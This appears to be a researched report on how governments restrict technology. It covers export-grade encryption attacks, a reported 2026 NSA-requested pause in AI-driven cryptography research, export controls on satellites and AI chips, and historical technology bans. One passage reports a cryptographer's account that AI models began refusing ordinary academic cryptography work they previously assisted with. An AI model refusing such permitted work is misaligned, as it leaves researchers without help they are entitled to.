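Some of the harm from export controls came much later. Web servers kept the old export-grade options so that old browsers could still connect, and many operators never switched them off. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone between a browser and a server secretly asks the server for a weak 512-bit RSA key. Some browsers accepted the key although they hadn't requested it. Breaking it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted would supply such a key, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website.

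Two months later, researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam, on the method that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman had discovered. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of those sites used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of calculations for that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. American websites were exposed to both attacks, although the rules had aimed to weaken only foreigners' encryption.

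### The pause of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

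All of this is on the record, and Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed part of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed his agency.

Neither company mentioned a pause in its research in the joint statement. The evidence for one comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Reuters reported on 6 December, in a story that appears as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It relied on two unnamed sources. They also said the NSA was considering three further steps:

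- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would see significant code-breaking discoveries first.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptography.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) does describe a directive to the three companies, but calls the NSA's legal authority unclear.

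Accounts differ on which companies paused and when. Reuters' sources said Google had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report that names no sources, dated the private talks to the summer and said it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had made the request only weeks earlier, and that it also wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

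Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dated OpenAI's pause to November and the order to stop to the week before the NSA's public warning of 2 December. An order that late couldn't have caused Anthropic to stop in October. Either the date is wrong, or Anthropic stopped after an earlier request or by its own choice. On 30 November, Anthropic also announced a theoretical attack on some newer encryption, but its researchers could have finished that work before a pause began.

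It is also uncertain how far OpenAI acted on its own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI stopped at the NSA's request. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same report as saying only that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that could break encryption. OpenAI declined to give Reuters further comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, without confirming a pause, that the government was right to decide how such research happened and who saw the results.

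On 8 December the NSA said publicly that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency said it was helping the companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. This could be a denial of the pause, or it could mean the agency doesn't think a pause in one field slows technology as a whole.

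### Time to replace old systems

The best argument for the NSA's approach is that replacing cryptography takes a long time. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It warned that cryptography is built so deeply into some devices that owners may have to replace the hardware. Web servers still supported export-grade encryption fifteen years after the government stopped requiring it, so many organisations will probably be slow to switch again.

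Secrecy can also protect old messages. The NSA said foreign adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, hoping to decrypt it later. New encryption can't protect a message that someone has already copied, but the message may matter less if nobody can read it for ten more years.

A pause also leaves less to steal. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. The NSA's own history shows that the danger is real and that moving secrets to the agency doesn't remove it. Former employees told the Washington Post that the agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. In April 2017 an unknown group published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and a month later criminals or spies used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

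These arguments support keeping a known attack secret while people replace the systems it threatens, which is common practice in computer security. They give less support to stopping the search for more weaknesses. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended that search because it gives defenders time to act and because cryptographers trust a system only after many attempts to break it have failed. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by a Washington think tank, argues that limits on the search could leave American companies and the government more exposed.

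Other researchers may find the same weaknesses. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Suppose three foreign laboratories each have a 20% chance per year of finding a given weakness, independently of one another. The chance that none of them finds it is about 51% during a one-year replacement programme (0.8³) and 13% during a three-year one (0.8⁹).

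A pause therefore helps more if foreign laboratories mostly steal American work, because it slows them too. If they mostly make their own discoveries, it slows only the people trying to find and repair weaknesses first. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math" and that he therefore expected foreign companies to continue the research.

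Soghoian also objected to the NSA's double role of protecting American communications and reading foreign ones. A first look at every discovery would let the agency use a weakness before anyone repaired it. He told Reuters, in a passage quoted by Wheatley, that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". There is evidence for both roles. The NSA allowed IBM to strengthen DES against an attack that the public didn't know about. But in 2014 the US standards agency withdrew a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it. In December 2026 the NSA at least acted publicly as a protector, since it may no longer be able to read systems that move to stronger encryption.

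### Who held the lead, and what the state could compel

In the 1970s the agencies were usually ahead of outsiders. They could keep their discoveries secret without anyone else's cooperation, and they lost control only when outsiders caught up. In 2026 private companies made the discoveries and told the government. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new suggests that the British and American agencies hadn't already made it, although an agency that had would be unlikely to admit it.

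In 1978, the NSA had formal powers over cryptographers but could hardly find them, because a mathematician at any university could work on ciphers with a pencil and never apply for a patent. AI research in 2026 depends on models and computing power that a few companies control, so the NSA could reach most of the leading American work by talking to three companies. VandeHei reported that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

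The same companies can restrict other people's research. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that AI models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, calls the companies' safety concerns legitimate but fears that the NSA could now gain the control over academic cryptography that it failed to win in earlier decades. University cryptographers can still use open-weight models or work without AI, but they might fall behind colleagues with access to the best models.

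The government's power to compel the companies looks weaker than its influence over them. Secrecy orders and general classification rules wouldn't normally cover a company's independent research if it doesn't try to patent the results. Classification might, however, cover the work of a small team under the NSA's direction. Export rules on technical knowledge could keep foreign employees away from some work, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Any rule against publishing would again raise the free-speech question from Bernstein's case. A rule about which questions a commercial AI model may answer might be easier to defend in court.

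So far the companies appear to have cooperated without a formal order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded them that they had promised, in a voluntary agreement with the White House, to act responsibly. Companies that want the government's goodwill on other matters have a reason to cooperate. Their researchers may be less willing, since Reuters' sources described frustration inside the companies.

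Such cooperation can also gain much less time than it could in the 1970s. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and apply to cryptography, Chinese models will reach the level of Anthropic's October models in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, and they are moving faster than most organisations will.

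## What do export controls do to a technology's spread and pace?

American limits on encryption exports failed partly because foreigners could write the same software themselves. Satellites and advanced computer chips are much harder to copy, so they are a better test of what export controls can achieve.

### Two lists and a licence

The United States keeps two main lists of controlled exports. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items, nearly all of which need a licence for any destination. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge. Whether a dual-use item needs a licence depends on how advanced it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people, and most sales to them need a licence,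 even for ordinary goods.

In 2019 only 0.4% of American exports by value required a licence from the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The department reviewed about 33,000 applications for goods that year and denied just over 1%. These figures understate the effect of the controls, because exporters who expect a refusal often don't apply.

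The controls can also cover goods made abroad. A chip from a factory in Taiwan may need an American licence if it was made with American technology or tools. This matters a lot for AI because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, relies on Taiwanese factories.

If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, US law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Chinese nationals accounted for about 44% of the deemed-export cases that the Commerce Department reviewed in 2019, and the department denied only about 0.2% of all deemed-export applications.

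Changing a control list can take months, but the US Commerce Department can immediately require one company to get a licence for a named item by sending it an "is-informed" letter. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that Commerce can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a foreign military user, and that it rarely does so. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, and Anthropic in June 2026.

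The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 could have led to much broader controls. Under the act, the president had to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and require licences for exporting them to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department named 14 fields to consider, including AI, biotechnology, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. Companies asked for narrow rules and mostly got them. By June 2021 the department had controlled only particular items, such as software that automates the analysis of geographic images and a disposable chamber for growing microbes. Some members of Congress complained that the department was moving too slowly.

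Published science is mostly exempt from export controls. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, those results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that needs to control them should classify them. The directive cited a National Academy of Sciences study, which had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the Soviet Union's gains from American technology.

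The directive also made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out a loophole in the directive, although the Pentagon reaffirmed the policy in 2010.

The export regulations contain similar exemptions for published information and for research that scientists intend to publish, regardless of who funds it. An AI company that posts a model's parameters online may therefore avoid controls that would apply if it sold the same file privately to a foreign customer. This is odd for a law meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, but a broader law would conflict with free speech and normal scientific practice.

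### Effects at home

An export control can delay a product for everyone if foreigners help to make it. In 2022 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to send its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported that the letter put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk and might also stop Nvidia from finishing the H100. Within days the government let Nvidia continue developing the chip. The H100 became the standard chip for training AI models in the United States, so a refusal could have slowed American AI too.

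Deemed exports create a similar problem inside companies. If two people on a team of ten need licences, the company can wait for the licences, keep those two away from part of the work, or replace them. Each choice may slow the project.

Controls can also help customers at home by leaving more for them to buy. When Commerce relaxed its rules on some chips for China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that there was enough supply in the United States. After it tightened the rules again in November, Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The tighter rules probably made computing power slightly cheaper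 for everyone else, though they may not be the only reason for the fall.

### Satellites as munitions

The United States treated commercial satellites as munitions from 1976 until 1996, when it moved them to the Commerce Department's more lenient export list. Around that time, two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find out why. American officials feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress blamed the looser controls and ordered satellites back onto the Munitions List from 15 March 1999.

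American satellite manufacturers then lost much of their market. *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) cites an industry association's figures showing that their share of the world market fell from 75% to 45% in less than two years. The Space Review gave their average share as 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory found a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. These sources evidently counted different things, but they all show a large decline.

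European companies began to advertise satellites that needed no American licence because they contained no American parts. The companies called these satellites "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations that govern munitions exports.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argued that the controls got too much of the blame for American satellite companies' troubles. These companies had 69% of the market in 2013, while their satellites were still on the Munitions List. Their worst years coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several of them. By 2013 the main European seller had given up its ITAR-free satellites, and its most successful model had turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers hadn't obtained licences.

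Hoffner also pointed out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer orders it. Most satellites launched in 2000 were therefore ordered by 1997. If the industry association counted revenue this way, the new controls could have caused little of the fall it reported in 2000. The recovery by 2013 is better evidence of the controls' effect, because customers ordered those satellites while the strict controls were in force. But if the 2013 figure includes satellites for the US military, which foreign companies had little chance of competing to build, it is weaker evidence about exports.

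The controls did have some cost. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of all American space revenue. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to overstate such losses. The controls probably caused a moderate part of the decline, but not most of it.

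There is little sign that American export controls on satellites held China back. The Space Review reported that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the controls and bought European ones instead. China launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that strict controls on widely available satellites "will not stop development of foreign, and possibly adversarial, space assets". The controls also left the United States knowing less about what other countries were building, because those countries stopped buying American parts.

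The two departments still wanted some licensing because a country with little experience in space could use commercial parts for basic military communications or jamming. Congress let the president move most commercial satellites back to Commerce's list but kept the ban on selling them to China. The move happened in November 2014.

### Chips for China

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A country that loses access to these companies can't simply switch to other sellers the way China did with satellites.

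The United States has used this advantage since 2022, though it has changed its rules repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia needs licences to sell its best chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2022 | New rules cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and Americans who help Chinese chip plants | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits catch chips that Nvidia had modified for China | Tighter |
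| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires licences for chips worldwide and for the parameters of some closed models | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs licences for the H20, its next chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce considers sales of the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming denial | Looser |
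| May 2026 | Commerce confirms that foreign units of Chinese companies need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | New rules cover data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia adapted to the early rules by designing chips just below the limits. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections. The Commerce Department extended the rule to cover the H800 in October 2023, but the Chinese company DeepSeek could keep using the ones it already had. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, and the model's quality surprised many Americans.

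Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Some data centres for training frontier models have more than 100,000 such chips.

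Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commerce also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters.

Enforcement has depended on politics as well as law. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce announced that the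 Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule.

### How far the controls set China back

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. Later that year, one of Reuters' sources on the cryptography pause cited estimates of 90 days. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months.

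These figures don't directly measure the effect of the controls, because American companies have more money and started earlier, so they would probably have led anyway. A rough calculation gives the delay that a chip shortage should cause. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI by two-thirds each year, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power can match the rival's model after about two years (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). With a fifth, it needs about a year and a half, and with half, about eight months.

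Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China had about 15%. Because China had a fifth as much, the calculation predicts a gap of a year and a half, about two and a half times the average gap Epoch AI measured. Chinese developers must have made up the difference in other ways.

Smuggling was one way around the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade is secret. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies obtained, legally or illegally, through foreign subsidiaries.

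Another way was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder, which also makes the effect of the government's controls harder to measure. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these defences, according to one of The Business Times' unnamed sources. The new chip rule took effect only that month, so it can't explain most of the delay so far, but the source thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

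Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the matter. If Moonshot is six months behind now, its yearly releases each bring the same improvement as before, and American progress continues at its present pace, it will be a year behind after one year and eighteen months behind after two. The real effect may be smaller, because a company that releases half as often can put more work into each model. Moonshot's forecast is also for a complete cut-off, and the Commerce Department may still grant some licences.

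### Substitutes and lost sales

Chinese companies have more reason to buy from Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, than they did in 2021. Critics of export controls argue that the controls will end China's dependence on American chips by pushing it to make its own. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, analysts had expected Nvidia to deliver about a million H20 chips to China in 2024. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, which would still leave a large shortage.

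China is also trying to build its own machines for making the chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which worked but hadn't yet made usable chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling such machines to China since 2019, so if the project succeeds in 2030, the restriction will have lasted about eleven years by then.

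While its larger model was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If the claim is true, the shortage may have encouraged a discovery that other developers can use too.

Nvidia has also lost most of its Chinese business, partly because of the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The Chinese government had also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed its sale again. Nvidia could afford the loss better than the satellite makers could. Its annual revenue grew from $27 billion to about $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply.

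Export controls therefore seem to work best when a technology has few suppliers and other customers will buy what the rival can't. AI chips met both conditions, while satellites in the early 2000s met neither. The chip controls have restricted China's access to the best hardware and probably delayed its models by some months, but they have not prevented it from developing advanced AI. The November 2026 rule could lengthen the delay.

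Export controls haven't noticeably delayed the most advanced models, which American companies make. The controls therefore barely affect forecasts of when such a model will first exist, but a forecast of when several rival countries will have one could be wrong by a year or more.

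## Which technologies have governments banned or long delayed?

Export controls mostly restrict which foreigners may have a technology, but governments have also banned some technologies outright and regulated others so heavily that they arrived years late. Writers on the subject often begin with a few stories from before 1800, most of which historians now dispute.

### Four old stories

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan almost completely abandoned firearms for more than 200 years after 1637. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, lists a Japanese gun ban that lasted a century in *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, says the ban lasted 250 years in *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog.

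Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. In 1588 Japan's ruler ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mainly enforced limits on carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to shoot the boars and deer that ate their crops. Villagers in the major parts of one domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In another domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the local warriors had 200.

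Perrin may still be partly right about innovation. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shogunate, Japan's military government, deliberately ended improvements in gun-making. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, also describes tight restrictions on making guns, but adds that gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate. Two centuries of peace would have reduced demand for better guns anyway.

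Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets from China, some of them as far as East Africa. The Ming court then stopped the voyages, and Kelly counts a three-century ban on exploration ships. The court had first banned private overseas trade in 1371, long before Zheng He sailed, so that ban can't explain why the voyages ended. The voyages were an expensive government project that lost its supporters at court. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls the content, length and effect of the sea bans highly debatable. Officials intended the bans to stop piracy and rebellion, and enforced them much more strictly at some times than at others.

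Turkish-Muslim printing started late in the Ottoman Empire, but the state may not have caused the delay. The first Turkish-Muslim press opened in 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's, although Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul since the 1490s. Many books blame bans by two earlier sultans. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced that claim to a rumour in early modern Europe and concluded that the sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists other explanations, including opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic script.

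Elizabeth I of England supposedly refused William Lee a patent for his stocking-knitting machine in 1589 because it would make beggars of her poor subjects. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traced the words attributed to the queen to an 1831 book, whose author relied on what old stocking makers had told him. According to Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024), the first document that mentions Lee is from 1600, and the 1589 date first appears in a work from 1677.

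Even if the story is true, Elizabeth didn't ban the machine. A patent was a monopoly, and Lee could use his machine without one. Parliament was also growing angry about the many monopolies Elizabeth had given to courtiers, which would have been a reason to refuse Lee one. Lee eventually moved to France, but most of his workmen returned to England with their machines. England had about 700 of the machines in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714.

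According to Maas, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

A government strong enough to suppress a technology may instead use that strength against the technology's opponents. Two centuries after Lee, the British state used force to protect his machine. From 1811, textile workers known as Luddites broke stocking frames in and around Nottinghamshire. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and cut wages, and mostly didn't want to go back to knitting by hand. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The historian Eric Hobsbawm put the force sent against the Luddites at 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Atlas Obscura puts the number of Luddites hanged in the dozens.

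### Rockets, weapons and embryos

The records are better for the twentieth century, when governments gave up several technologies that engineers or generals had wanted. From 1958 to 1965 the United States funded Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft that would drop small nuclear bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the blasts. A small model flew using ordinary explosives in 1959. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which made it illegal to test the nuclear version.

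The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Orion, complained in *Death of a Project* (1965) that politics had suppressed a major new technology for the first time in modern history. But he also blamed the Defense Department, NASA and other scientists. NASA had already chosen chemical rockets for its Moon landings, and the Air Force couldn't find a convincing military use for Orion. France and China never joined the treaty and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Neither built a nuclear-pulse rocket, though their space programmes were small.

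Giving up biological weapons was a more serious sacrifice. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a treaty that took effect in 1975 forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty has no inspectors, but Sandberg thinks a strong taboo and general political agreement have limited the spread of these weapons, at least for now. The first countries to give them up also had nuclear weapons, and generals had practical reasons to do without them, since germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops.

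Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before any army used it. A 1995 agreement forbids lasers designed to blind people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first such ban since one on exploding bullets in 1868. Armies still developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors. Governments could accept a 1977 treaty against using the weather as a weapon even more easily, because the United States had tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War with unreliable results. Nobody has made the method militarily useful since.

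In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Most countries soon banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because very few people want the technology. Infertile couples can use other treatments, and cloning is risky. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, their most successful method produced two healthy babies from 21 surrogate mothers.

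A limit on funding had much less effect. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private donors and several American states paid for embryonic stem cell research instead, and the research continued in the United States and abroad.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. Despite such rules, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

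Demand for heritable editing is low partly because most couples who carry a genetic disease can test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Demand could rise if editing became safe and parents wanted it for other traits. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study heritable editing. Efficient editing tools date only from 2012, so a few years of restraint are weak evidence that the bans will last.

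### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wrote papers on how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The US government had funded both. That December its advisory board on biosecurity, which couldn't forbid publication, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the methods in case someone used them to cause a pandemic.

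In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full, partly because nobody had a workable way to share the methods only with the people who needed them. After seeing revised versions in March, the American board also supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

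The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, because European controls on dual-use goods cover knowledge about dangerous viruses. The controls exempt basic scientific research, and he thought his work qualified. He first said he would publish without a licence, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

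Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed a licence. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 because the government had granted the licence and the employer no longer had anything to gain from the case. This left the Dutch government's power to restrict publication unsettled, as with American secrecy orders and encryption rules.

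The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year, but later restrictions on the research itself lasted longer. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials first halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten. The pause never applied to laboratories that used private or foreign money. It ended in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals replaced it.

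In May 2025, President Donald Trump went further and ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, until the government had a new policy. He also ended funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran, and asked for a plan to govern research that receives no federal money. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer. The government missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

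It is hard to estimate how much was lost because of these pauses. Supporters of the research think it helps with developing vaccines and spotting dangerous strains early, while critics think an accident could kill millions of people. The number of halted projects doesn't measure how much knowledge was lost or how much risk was reduced.

### Measuring ordinary regulation

Governments more often delay technologies through ordinary regulation, usually without intending to stop them. The cost of a delay is easier to estimate when the product eventually went on sale, because economists can see how much people were willing to pay for it.

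Engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, proposed cellular telephones in 1947. AT&T gave regulators a detailed plan in 1971, but arguments over radio frequencies and who should run the networks went on for years. Commercial service began in October 1983. The economist Jerry Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, blamed regulators for roughly a decade of delay and estimated consumers' losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

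Hausman compared prices and subscriptions across American cities to estimate how demand changed with price, then calculated how much more customers would have paid than they did. Suppose a service earns $10 billion a year and a 10% price increase would reduce the quantity sold by 5%. If demand keeps falling in a straight line, it reaches zero at three times the present price. Current customers would then be willing to pay twice the present price on average, so they get another $10 billion a year in benefit beyond what they pay. The method's weakness is that nobody has observed demand at such high prices.

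The length of the delay is also uncertain. A service that started in the early 1970s would probably have had few customers, because microprocessors first went on sale in 1971 and the first American handheld phone still cost about $4,000 in 1983. Japan was the first country to offer cellular car phones, in 1979, about four years before the United States.

For nuclear power, the estimates come mostly from construction costs. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the cheapest plants begun around 1967 cost $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt.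 A tenfold increase is possible, but only for the most expensive plants.

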